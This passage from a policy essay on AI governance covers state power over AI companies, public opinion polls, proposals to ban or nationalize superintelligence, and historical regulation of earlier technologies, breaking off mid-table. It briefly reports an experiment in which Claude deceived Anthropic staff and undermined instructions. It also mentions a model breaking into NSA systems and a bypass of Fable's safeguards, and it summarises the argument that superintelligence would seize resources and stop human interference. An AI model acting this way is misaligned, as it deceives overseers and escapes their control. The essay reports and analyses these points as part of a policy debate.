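- Neither the military nor the police could use fully autonomous weapons inside the country.
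- Autonomous weapons used elsewhere would have to answer to courts, legislation and senior officers. A legal panel or the courts might hold an off switch, or developers might train the weapons to respond to legitimate authority.
- A person or organization facing adverse government action, such as a prosecution or a regulatory penalty, would have access to AI at least as capable as the government's.

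Patel also wants to restrain AI surveillance, so the ban on bulk purchases is common ground. The right to equally capable AI is newer, and it conflicts with the power to block releases. If the government barred the public from using a model but kept using it to prepare prosecutions, defendants could not have an equally capable one. Congress would have to keep officials from using a blocked model in prosecutions or give defendants supervised access to it.

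Another problem with the limits on the state is that Anthropic left them out of its framework. The framework covers developers' duties and society's defenses against attacks, while the limits on surveillance and weapons appear in the essay as ideas to consider. If Congress enacted the framework alone, officials would gain power over AI companies and lose none of their power to use AI against citizens. Amodei's own argument is a reason to pass the framework and the limits together.

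Companies and governments may also fail to check each other. A developer that needs officials' goodwill to sell its best model and earns money from military contracts has good reason to cooperate with them. Courts and independent evaluators would then have to do much of the checking.

### The charge of hypocrisy

Many people who had long called for AI regulation supported Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen saw this as a contradiction, writing that "every single person who was in favor of government control of AI" was now "opposed to government control of AI".

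Wiblin (2026), who has called for more oversight for years, replies that it matters how a government gets involved, on what terms and for what purpose. A person can support a law that lets a fire chief close streets for public safety and still object when the chief closes them at random and demands bribes to let people through. Similarly, a person can want public oversight of AI training and oppose forcing a company to assist with domestic surveillance. Wiblin adds that the Pentagon could simply have ended the contract. Instead it applied the supply chain risk label, which it had previously used only for foreign adversaries.

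Wiblin's reply rebuts the charge of hypocrisy, because Andreessen used one phrase for two very different things. But it does not answer Patel. The example of the corrupt fire chief even supports Patel's case, since the chief abuses a power that a well-meant law gave him, as Patel predicts an AI regulator would. To answer Patel, supporters of oversight need rules that limit when a regulator may use its powers, and a court that can overturn its decisions.

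A legal basis alone does not separate oversight from coercion, as the June directive against Anthropic shows. The government relied on export controls, so the directive had at least a claimed legal basis. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reports that officials first gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos, after Amazon reported a way around Fable's safeguards. Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* reports that Amodei told Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the controls meant the model could not remain available, and that Lutnick reportedly replied, "That's the point." Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that the government lifted its restrictions on Fable by June 30.

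Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company complied, but said that a power to block models should belong to "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Those conditions matter because a statute offers little protection unless it specifies in advance what officials must show and lets someone else overrule them.

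Anthropic had proposed safeguards of this kind before the directive arrived, so it did not invent them to escape the order. But it was still judging its own case, and it disputed the government's facts. A block that followed a fair procedure but hurt Anthropic would be a harder test of its sincerity.

Wiblin also discusses a different objection from Palmer Luckey, the founder of the military contractor Anduril. Luckey asks whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. Even a contract term against targeting civilians requires someone to decide who is a civilian, and he thinks a supplier should have no say in that. Wiblin accepts that this might be a good reason to find another supplier, but not to punish the old one. As long as other suppliers exist, a company that declines to sell leaves the decision with the government. If only one company had the best model,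 its refusal would amount to a veto, and Luckey's objection would be much stronger.

### The charge of self-interest

Anthropic might also gain from the rules it proposes. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, accuses it of "regulatory capture", meaning that it uses fear of AI to obtain rules that only it can easily follow. Fortune (2025) reported the accusation in October, and Sacks repeated it in August 2026. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Sacks comparing a new regulator to the state offices that license American drivers. Sacks predicts long queues of models waiting for approval while China faces no such delay.

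Amodei answered in a post on X that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it supports exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most advanced models. But Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, notes that startups dispute whether revenue exemptions spare them the cost of compliance. He warns that high compliance costs and vague safety standards can favor established companies.

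Suppose compliance costs $50 million a year. A company that has just reached $500 million in annual revenue would spend 10 percent of it on compliance. Anthropic, whose revenue in August was running at $65 billion a year according to Kahn, would spend less than 0.1 percent. The exemption that protects small startups does nothing for a challenger that has just outgrown it. A fee or duty that rose with revenue would reduce the larger company's advantage.

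The power to block releases, however, could hurt the leading company, because the company with the most capable model is likely to be the first to cross a danger threshold. In June, Anthropic had to withdraw its best products while its competitors' models stayed on sale. A company that wanted only to burden its rivals would probably ask for expensive paperwork without this power.

Kahn himself thinks safety rules and competition can coexist. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety and labor rules, although large chains probably find compliance easier. The comparison understates the risk to competition in AI, because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model, and losing one competitor matters more in an industry with only a few. Anthropic's interest is a good reason to check who pays under each provision, including those in the bill it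 circulated in Congress in October 2026, but it has no bearing on whether a dangerous model should go on sale.

### Public opinion

Americans tend to support binding rules and to distrust the companies that propose them. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) questioned 1,690 US adults on June 18 and 19, a week after the directive against Anthropic. Its margin of error was 2.8 percentage points.

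| What Verasight asked | Answers |
|---|---|
| Do you support federal authority to block an AI system's release "if it is found to pose a risk"? | 81% support, 19% oppose |
| Do you support compulsory review of the most powerful systems by independent evaluators before deployment? | 89% support |
| Who should "generally have the final say" when the government and AI companies disagree about safety? | Government 49%, companies 15%, not sure 35% |
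| Whom do you trust more to determine whether "the model" is safe? | US government 30%, Anthropic 14%, not familiar enough 56% |
| What are AI companies' proposed regulations primarily designed to do? | Benefit the companies 43%, protect the public 9%, both equally 15%, not sure 33% |

The 81 percent figure probably overstates how settled opinion is. Verasight's questions about support offered no "not sure" option, and between a third and more than half of respondents chose that option on the questions that did offer it. The questions about support also presuppose that somebody has correctly found a risk, whereas Patel worries that officials will make such findings dishonestly.

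In other polls, support for regulation depends heavily on the question. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults, found 86 percent in favor of making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". In March, RMG Research asked 1,000 registered voters which was the bigger risk, limited regulation or strict rules that "might allow countries like China to become the world leader". Napolitan News (2026) reported that 43 percent chose limited regulation, 33 percent chose strict rules and 23 percent were not sure. The two questions differ in more than the mention of China, but support for regulation clearly looks weaker when people weigh it against a rival's lead.

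People also want regulation from a government they don't expect to do it well. In a February Pew survey of US adults, 67 percent had little or no confidence in the government "to regulate use of AI effectively", and 59 percent had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that doubt about the government rose from 54 to 74 percent among Democrats between 2024 and 2026, and fell from 70 to 61 percent among Republicans. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican in that period, so many people may have been judging the administration in power more than the government's general ability to regulate AI.

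This may be why more people trust independent experts than any agency to regulate AI. In *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Navigator Research asked people to pick the three bodies they most trusted to do so. Forty-eight percent chose experts outside government and industry, 33 percent chose a new federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration, and 21 percent chose AI companies. Yet 74 percent of voters in a Harris poll wanted a "bipartisan government agency" to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026). Many voters seem willing to accept a government regulator if neither party controls it.

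## The case for a ban or for state control

Amodei thinks the most powerful AI systems may soon resemble nuclear materials more than airplanes. Other people already see superintelligence that way and conclude that private companies should not control it, no matter how good the regulator is. Some want to stop everyone, including governments, from building it. Others expect the government to take control of it, and most of them think it should.

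### The argument for prohibition

The best-known advocates of a ban are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue roughly as follows:

1. Engineers don't write an AI model's behavior line by line. They train the model on data until it performs well, and they can't inspect the result to find out what goals it has.
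2. A model that behaves well in tests may still want something its developers don't want. The difference may appear only when the model is powerful enough to act on it.
3. A superintelligence with such goals would have reason to take resources that people need and to stop them from interfering, and it would win the conflict.
4. Engineers learn from plane crashes and build better planes. After this failure nobody would be left to try again.

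If they are right, it makes little difference who builds a superintelligence, because a careful company or an elected government would lose control of it too. Pre-release approval wouldn't help much either, because the model could do damage from inside the laboratory, and nobody has a test that shows what it would do once people could no longer stop it.

Yudkowsky has held this view for years. In a 2023 essay for TIME, he wrote that he had not signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4 because he thought the letter asked for too little.

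Some evidence supports the first two steps. Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* quotes Amodei describing an experiment in which Anthropic gave Claude training data suggesting that the company was evil. Claude then deceived Anthropic's employees and undermined their instructions. In the incidents of summer 2026, developers also lost track of their own models. But the damage was limited, so we can learn little from them about whether a failure by a far more capable system would be final.

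Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 percent might want a long pause but not a permanent ban. A 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, similarly calls for a prohibition on building superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it.

In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that governments already ban dangerous technologies, such as chemical weapons. They argue that forbidding one more line of research would matter a lot to the AI industry but would add little to state power. They want a high bar for such bans and think superintelligence easily clears it. Their proposed treaty would also forbid governments to build superintelligence,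 so no official would possess it.

A flat ban answers Patel better than it may seem to, because an official who enforces it has no approvals to trade for political favors. But this works only if everyone can tell which systems the ban covers.

### The Sanders and Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and unveiled the full bill on September 23. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

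The bill proposed by Sanders and Casar would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. It would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic's framework uses the same figure to help decide which developers must publish risk reports. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department. They would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

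Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what Sen. Bernie Sanders' office calls the "corporate death penalty" (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). The bill would also make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use measures such as export controls to prevent it abroad.

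The definition of superintelligence is a problem. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's September 3 summary, included any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. OpenAI released its Astra model the same day, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios. So the summary's definition could have covered a product already on sale. According to Stan, the later text requires a system to beat human performance in most domains or tasks, or to be able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The first test still sets a much lower bar than the usual meaning of superintelligence. Its result also depends heavily on whether officials compare the system with an average person or an expert.

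Casar also highlighted a ban on systems that show "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists these as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Existing models have deceived people in experiments, so an official could apply the deception criterion to almost any of them. A president could also use this wording as in Patel's example, by calling criticism of his tariffs deceptive. The pause has no fixed end date, and a president could prolong it by understaffing the department.

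Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who endorsed the bill, one of whom considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted a more measured approach. Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass the then Republican-controlled Congress. Earlier that month, Irwin (2026) had written in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that such bills were making no progress and that few working weeks remained in the session.

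### Whether enforcing a ban concentrates power

Whoever enforces a ban may become dangerous. In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, thedavidsj argues that controlling the world's supply of computing power would give someone enormous power, because the controls would have to be severe and the whole economy needs computing power. A politician who took over such a system might use it to stay in office permanently. thedavidsj thinks the resulting society could be worse than human extinction, because it could contain vast suffering and almost no liberty. On this view, a ban would probably create more risk than it prevented.

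thedavidsj, who advised the federal government on export controls for AI chips, also rejects the comparison with uranium. In large quantities, uranium is useful mainly for bombs and electricity. Inspectors can watch the power plant and ignore the millions of people who use its electricity. AI chips have countless legitimate uses, and thedavidsj spent months looking for a technical way to detect only the dangerous ones without intruding on everyone else, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

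Scott Alexander disputes this picture in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He defends Plan A, a July 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes Plan A as a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries move slowly towards superintelligence without racing in secret. Chip factories, their customers and data centers would register with the government and submit to inspections. Data centers that train AI would also publish basic facts about their work and prove that they are running the code they claim to run. Alexander compares these rules to American controls on Xanax and Adderall, which burden factories, pharmacies, doctors and patients without turning the country into a police state.

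His case depends on the difference between AI chips and ordinary computers. A leading AI chip, the H100, costs about $40,000 and isn't used in phones. According to Plan A, training one frontier model on linked ordinary devices would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. The largest successful training run on scattered hardware has reached about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, and it used AI chips. A regulator could therefore monitor the large data centers without monitoring anyone else.

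In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026), who runs the campaign group ControlAI, makes a similar point in support of a full ban. Miotti notes that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced AI chips, using machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. The largest data centers use as much power as small cities, and satellites can see them.

But Plan A lets AI advance under a rising ceiling, whereas a permanent ban has to keep working as the technology improves. Suppose that training a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips today, and that better algorithms cut that number by two-thirds each year. Training one would take about 400 chips after five years and about two after ten. Inspectors who began with giant data centers would end up having to search offices and homes.

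Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a consumer laptop might be enough for serious AI development in ten years if chips and algorithms keep improving, and they conclude that governments should also stop those improvements. That makes the ban much more intrusive than their comparison with chemical weapons implies. An inspector can count chips, but a better algorithm may exist only in a researcher's notes. Their book also suggests making it illegal to keep more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. At Alexander's price, eight H100s cost about $320,000, which a small company or a university department could afford.

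It also matters who can switch off the chips. Plan A would eventually let either the United States or China halt work in the data centers it covers, which would make it hard for either government to build superintelligence without the other's knowledge. A single authority that could halt everyone else's chips and exempt its own would be far more dangerous, because it could use a worldwide ban to gain a monopoly.

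Alexander admits that Plan A has drawbacks. It would stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030, but would make them publish the research behind their models so that others could build comparable ones. He worries that a less idealistic government might pass the first rule and skip the second. He also points out that many controls already exist. In January 2026 the Trump administration required AI chipmakers to verify their customers' identities, as banks do, and to certify the physical security of the places their chips go.

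The objection that a ban concentrates power therefore depends heavily on how the ban is enforced. It is strong against a single authority that polices small clusters of chips and research itself with no end date, but weak against rival governments inspecting large data centers for a limited period. Dean Ball made a related complaint about the 2025 statement, saying that any workable version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign", according to thezvi in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

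How much risk from enforcement to accept also depends on the danger of doing nothing. If superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, even a fairly oppressive ban may be worth it, unless one agrees with thedavidsj that permanent tyranny could be worse than extinction. If the danger is much smaller, anything beyond the inspections is hard to justify.

### The argument from nuclear weapons

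Ben Thompson thinks the government cannot tolerate a company that has superintelligence, and his argument doesn't assume that the technology would escape human control. In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, written during the March 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, he starts from Amodei's comparison of selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson takes the comparison literally. The United States could bomb Iran but cannot easily bomb North Korea, because North Korea has nuclear weapons. If AI will matter as much as those weapons, he argues, a company that builds it and sets terms for its use is building a power that could rival the American military.

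Thompson concludes that Anthropic must let Congress and the president decide how the military uses its models. Otherwise, he writes, the government will either destroy the company or remove Amodei. He grants that current models are nowhere near powerful enough to rival the military, and he doesn't want Anthropic destroyed. His argument is mainly a prediction about how states respond to threats to their supremacy.

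Gruber (2026) quotes the technology journalist Nilay Patel, who called the article a "full-throated case for fascism", but Gruber himself read it as a case against rule by corporations.

The economist Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, sides with Thompson. He argues that a state that a private army can defeat can no longer make laws or protect anyone, which is why Americans may own guns but not working tanks or nuclear bombs. If Anthropic alone controlled a superintelligence that obeyed it, Smith writes, Amodei would in effect be "the Emperor of Earth". If several companies each had one, they would be warlords. Smith thinks no government, democratic or not, would let this happen.

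Thompson and Smith make a good case that a state will not let a company overpower it, but this doesn't show that the state must own or command the technology. A ban would also keep a company from overpowering the state, and a law that stopped any one company from getting too far ahead might do the same. Thompson favors open-weight models because he thinks the best defense against AI is more AI. This fits poorly with the nuclear comparison, since nobody proposes publishing bomb designs to make the world safer.

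### Aschenbrenner's prediction

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in a 2024 memo that by 2027 or 2028 the American government would have some form of project to build AI at or above human level, because it would not let a startup develop superintelligence. He didn't think this required outright nationalization. The AI companies might join more or less voluntarily, through defense contracts or a joint venture with the government and the large cloud providers.

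As of early December 2026 no such project exists, and private companies still own and train the frontier models. But Aschenbrenner was right that the government would intervene. Miotti quotes General Joshua Rudd, the head of the National Security Agency, as confirming that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. Aschenbrenner expected a shock of this kind to bring the government in. Washington responded with voluntary reviews, then with the export directive against Anthropic and with the Super Intelligence Force. In September, President Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and called AI a race that America was winning.

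The events of June suggest a different outcome from the one he predicted, though his deadline has not passed. Officials who can give a company 90 minutes to withdraw its best products already have much of the control that ownership would bring, without running a laboratory. In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, control also shifts gradually. Alexander describes this as a semi-nationalization in which the leading company and the most ambitious parts of the government merge and share the gains.

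### Nobody is qualified to be the steward

According to a summary of the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel rejects exclusive control by either companies or governments. "Nobody's qualified to be the stewards of superintelligence," he says in the podcast transcript. A government monopoly would also remove the last check from outside the state. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic could refuse to help with mass surveillance, and the public heard about the refusal. If the Pentagon had owned the laboratory, employees could still have resigned, but no company could have refused, and secrecy rules might have kept the dispute out of the news.

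Thompson replies that somebody will hold this power. He would rather it were the American government than Amodei, because voters can remove a president but not the head of a company. This is a fair point about today's military decisions, but it is less reassuring for a superintelligence, because a president who controlled one might use it to win elections or ignore them. Thompson also assumes that one person or institution must be in charge, whereas Patel hopes that competition among many developers will keep any one of them from dominating.

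The government could also share control among several institutions. Congress could decide whether to proceed, courts could review how agencies used the models, and several contractors could do the work. Each measure would help, and a contractor that could still refuse would preserve part of the outside check on the government. But better procedures help less with a state monopoly than with a ban, because an inspector who abuses his power under a ban can halt other people's AI, while a president who captures the monopoly gets the superintelligence.

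Yudkowsky and Soares would add that even a perfectly accountable government needs to be able to control the AI it builds. If it can't, nationalization only means that the accident happens in a state laboratory instead of a company's.

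## How free societies treated earlier powerful technologies

Thompson and Smith predict that no state will leave superintelligence in private hands, and even Patel doubts that any government will leave AI unregulated. American history is a partial test of these predictions. Steamboats, radio, atomic energy, recombinant DNA and strong encryption all alarmed people in their time, and the federal government treated them very differently from one another.

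### Steamboat boilers

Steamboats carried passengers for about 30 years before Congress passed a safety law for them. Robert Fulton's service on the Hudson began in 1807, and boilers were soon exploding. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites an estimate of 3,270 deaths between 1816 and 1848. *Blood and Steam* (2019) describes how states and towns tried to regulate the boats first. Congress considered bills after explosions in 1824 and 1830 but passed none. According to *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), owners objected, and Congress worried about whether it had the constitutional power to interfere with private property. In April 1838 the Moselle blew up near Cincinnati, killing 151 people, and Congress passed a law within three months.

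That law, the U.S. Congress's *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, relied heavily on punishment after the fact. A crew member whose negligence killed someone on board was guilty of manslaughter and faced up to ten years of hard labor. If a boiler burst, courts were to presume negligence until the owner proved otherwise. The act also required boiler inspections every six months, but it gave inspectors no standard to apply and made owners pay them $5 a visit. Langlois and colleagues report that inspections were often perfunctory or fraudulent. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay damages. The researchers found no measurable effect on explosions.

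The steamboat act of 1852 was much more specific. It limited a new high-pressure boiler 42 inches across, made of quarter-inch iron, to a working pressure of 110 pounds per square inch, and required inspectors to test it first with water at 165. Engineers and pilots needed licenses. Inspectors who refused to certify a boat had to give their reasons in writing, and the owner could appeal to a supervising inspector, whom the president had to choose for his knowledge of steam.

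This law seems to have worked. Langlois and colleagues projected the pre-1852 trend forward and found that explosions per mile traveled from 1853 to 1860 averaged about 60 percent below the projection. The projection is rough, and boats had already been getting safer, with explosions per mile falling by about 90 percent between 1825 and 1852 as builders and crews gained experience. The researchers suspect that federal research did more for safety than inspection did. In the 1830s the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to find out why boilers burst, and its team blew some up in a quarry. Only 500 copies of the report circulated at first, but in 1849 the Patent Office printed 10,000 copies of a new study with long extracts from it. The causes of explosions were therefore much better known when Congress set its pressure limits.

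The histories describe no politician who used boiler inspections against his opponents. The closest example of misuse is the Treasury Department's promotion of one patented warning device, the Evans safety guard. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) reports that the department had it installed on hundreds of boats by 1855. Engineers called the guards "intolerable nuisances" and got rid of them by the early 1860s. Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors* made the opposite complaint in 1853, that inspectors were "too free and easy" with the owners.

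The history of steam power gives some support to Patel's comparison with industrialization. Congress regulated passenger steamboats and left most other steam engines unregulated. But after 14 years in which punishment and weak inspections failed, it required those boats to be approved before use.

### Radio licenses

Congress began licensing radio transmitters in 1912, before broadcasting existed. *Documents of American Broadcasting* (Kahn, 1984) dates that system's breakdown to July 1926, when the attorney general advised that the secretary of commerce could not make stations keep to their assigned wavelengths. Stations then had a coordination problem, as they switched wavelengths and interfered with one another. Congress passed the Radio Act in February 1927, about seven years after commercial broadcasting began.

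Congress could have solved the problem of radio interference by assigning frequencies and enforcing the assignments. Instead, it told a new Federal Radio Commission to grant and renew licenses according to the "public interest, convenience, or necessity", a standard it did not define. The U.S. Code's *Telegraphs, Telephones, and Radiotelegraphs* limits broadcasting licenses to three years, and for a time Congress cut that limit to three months.

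The act also had safeguards much like those that supporters of AI oversight now want. No more than three of the five commissioners could belong to one party. Applicants had a right to a hearing before the commission refused them a license, and they could appeal a refusal to a federal court. Another clause denied the commission "the power of censorship", and Congress kept that clause in the 1934 act that created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) (*47 U.S.C. § 326*).

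These safeguards did not save the station of Robert Shuler, a Methodist preacher in Los Angeles. *Social Media Regulation in the Public Interest* (Samples and Matzko, 2020) describes how his broadcasts against corruption drove the district attorney and the city prosecutor from office. When his license came up for renewal, the former prosecutor represented the opponents. The commission's own examiner recommended renewal, but the commissioners refused it, partly because Shuler had inspired "political distrust and civic discord". The appeals court upheld them, reasoning that censorship meant stopping speech in advance, so the commission was free to judge a station by what it had already broadcast. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), by contrast, the Supreme Court protected a newspaper that had attacked local officials and that, unlike a radio station, needed no license.

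Presidents of both parties used the same weakness. Most newspapers opposed Franklin Roosevelt, who pressed the FCC to keep them out of radio. In 1941 the FCC stopped granting newspapers FM licenses while it held hearings, and the freeze continued for more than two years after the hearings ended. Under Kennedy and Johnson, Democrats used the Fairness Doctrine, an FCC rule that stations had to air contrasting views on controversial subjects. They monitored conservative programs and demanded free time to reply. *"Chilling" the Internet?* (Hazlett and Sosa, 1998) quotes a former Kennedy official who said the strategy was to "challenge and harass right-wing broadcasters" until the programs cost too much to continue. By the November 1964 election the campaign had produced 1,035 letters to stations, and many small stations dropped the programs.

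Nixon's adviser Charles Colson called the heads of CBS directly, about once a month. In 1972 he told the network's president that the White House was considering licensing the networks themselves and disrupting the renewal of station licenses. The following year CBS stopped broadcasting analysis immediately after presidential speeches, although its chairman denied that the government had intimidated him. The Benton Institute's *President Trump's threat to NBC's license is the very definition of Nixonian* reports that Nixon's allies also challenged the licenses of television stations owned by the Washington Post Company. A subject log of Nixon's White House tapes at the Miller Center lists license challenges, their effect and "the President's instructions", but doesn't quote him.

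Officials seldom had to take away a broadcast license to influence a station. A challenge to the license could bring large legal bills and long delays, and losing it would put the station out of business. According to Reason's *FCC Threats Against Jimmy Kimmel Echo a Century of Speech Control* (2025), Nixon's FCC chairman, Dean Burch, called this kind of pressure "regulation by raised eyebrow". The article compares it with the agency's threats over Kimmel's late-night show in 2025.

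Most of this history comes from critics of broadcast regulation, who have reason to pick the worst episodes. But Ray (1990), who ran the FCC's complaints division for 17 years, similarly found in *FCC The Ups and Downs of Radio TV Regulation* that politics had influenced the agency's decisions under both parties.

The checks on these abuses were slow, and some failed entirely:

- **Roosevelt:** Congress pressed the FCC until it ended the freeze on newspapers' licenses.
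- **Kennedy and Johnson:** No one stopped the campaign at the time. In *Red Lion* (1969) the Supreme Court upheld the rule behind it by eight votes to none. The justices did not know that the Democratic Party had helped to prepare the complaint in the case, which came out in a book by Fred Friendly in 1975.
- **Nixon:** A federal appeals court overturned an FCC ruling that gave Republicans airtime to answer a Democratic broadcast. CBS brought back its analysis after someone leaked a memo about its chairman's meeting with the White House. Samples and Matzko add that newspapers, which needed no license, led the resistance when broadcasters had gone quiet.

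The FCC abolished the Fairness Doctrine in 1987. Hazlett and Sosa found that radio news and talk programming then grew quickly, which suggests that the doctrine had suppressed the debate it was meant to promote.

### Atomic energy

Atomic energy had no period of private development comparable to the early decades of steam. The US Army built the first bombs in secret. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which became law less than a year after Hiroshima, kept nearly the whole field under government control. It barred private companies from owning fissionable material or the plants that made it. Under the act, information about designing atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it to generate power was secret from the moment it existed, unless the Atomic Energy Commission released it.

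The full monopoly lasted eight years. The government wanted a civilian power industry and worried about falling behind other countries, so in 1954 Congress let companies build and run reactors under license. The government still owned the fuel until 1964, and the rules on secret information stayed in force.

Control of nuclear secrets also gave officials power over the people who worked with them. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs and had later opposed a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb. The commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, was a personal enemy of Oppenheimer, and the FBI had listened to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers. In an open industry he could have found another employer, but nuclear policy work required a clearance, so the decision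 ended his role in it. The energy secretary annulled the decision in 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death.

In 1979 the government used the secrecy rules to try to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from publishing an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and said he had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The Justice Department argued that the law made the information secret wherever it came from. Judge Robert Warren recognized that an order against publication would be a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it is published, which American courts hardly ever allow. He granted the order because he thought that wrongly refusing it could contribute to nuclear war.

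The order kept the article out of print for about six months. In September, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published a letter by an amateur researcher, Charles Hansen, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped its case before any appeals court had ruled on the order, and the article appeared in November.

Officials had a serious reason to keep bomb designs out of circulation, so this was not simply a political abuse. But Morland wrote the article to argue that secrecy shut the public out of decisions about nuclear weapons, and the government used secrecy to silence him. The case ended because another publisher printed the letter in Madison, not because a court stopped the government.

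### Recombinant DNA

Biologists restricted research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, before the government did. Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from two viruses in 1972. Two years later Berg and other leading biologists publicly asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments, because an altered microbe might spread disease. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the risk.

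The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the 1975 Asilomar conference's recommendations on recombinant DNA research into guidelines in June 1976. They prohibited some experiments and sorted the rest into four levels of physical containment. The guidelines governed how researchers did the work and left them free to publish the results. They bound institutions that took NIH money, and companies mostly followed them voluntarily. Some cities went further. Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months and passed its own ordinance in 1977.

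Congress considered several bills to regulate recombinant DNA research in 1977 and 1978 but passed none. Scientists lobbied against them, and the early experiments produced no disaster. The NIH began to relax its guidelines at the end of 1978. The agency had plenty of discretion over what to permit, but there is no well-known case of a politician using the guidelines against an opponent.

### Encryption

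Strong encryption, which scrambles messages so that even a government cannot read them, was a military technology when civilian researchers took it up in the 1970s. Federal export law already treated it as a weapon. Americans could use any encryption within the country but needed a license to send it abroad, and officials counted posting encryption software on the internet as an export.

For years the government routinely approved only weak encryption products for export, often with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. In 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used a network of about 250 computers to find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. American companies could sell products with 128-bit keys at home, and those keys have about 300 trillion trillion times as many possible values. The export limit made American products less attractive abroad and left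 foreign customers easier to spy on.

The Clinton administration also wanted to keep its ability to listen in on domestic calls. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while two federal agencies each held half of a spare key. Police with legal authority could combine the halves to decrypt a call. The plan was voluntary, and few people wanted the chip. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could block the government's access, and the administration eventually dropped the plan.

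Daniel Bernstein challenged the export rules in court. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he had asked the State Department whether he could publish an encryption program he had written, and officials had told him he needed an arms export license. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in his favor. The majority held that source code can be a form of expression, and that the rules imposed a prior restraint because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion without adequate safeguards. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. The government loosened the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing, so *Bernstein* left no binding precedent.

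Officials used these powers to protect government surveillance, and there is little sign that they used them for party advantage. But they did put individuals under pressure. Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the free encryption program PGP, was under criminal investigation for about three years until prosecutors closed it in 1996 without charging him.

### What the cases support

| Technology | Time without special federal rules | What the rules covered | Political misuse | What checked it |
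|---|---|---|---|---|
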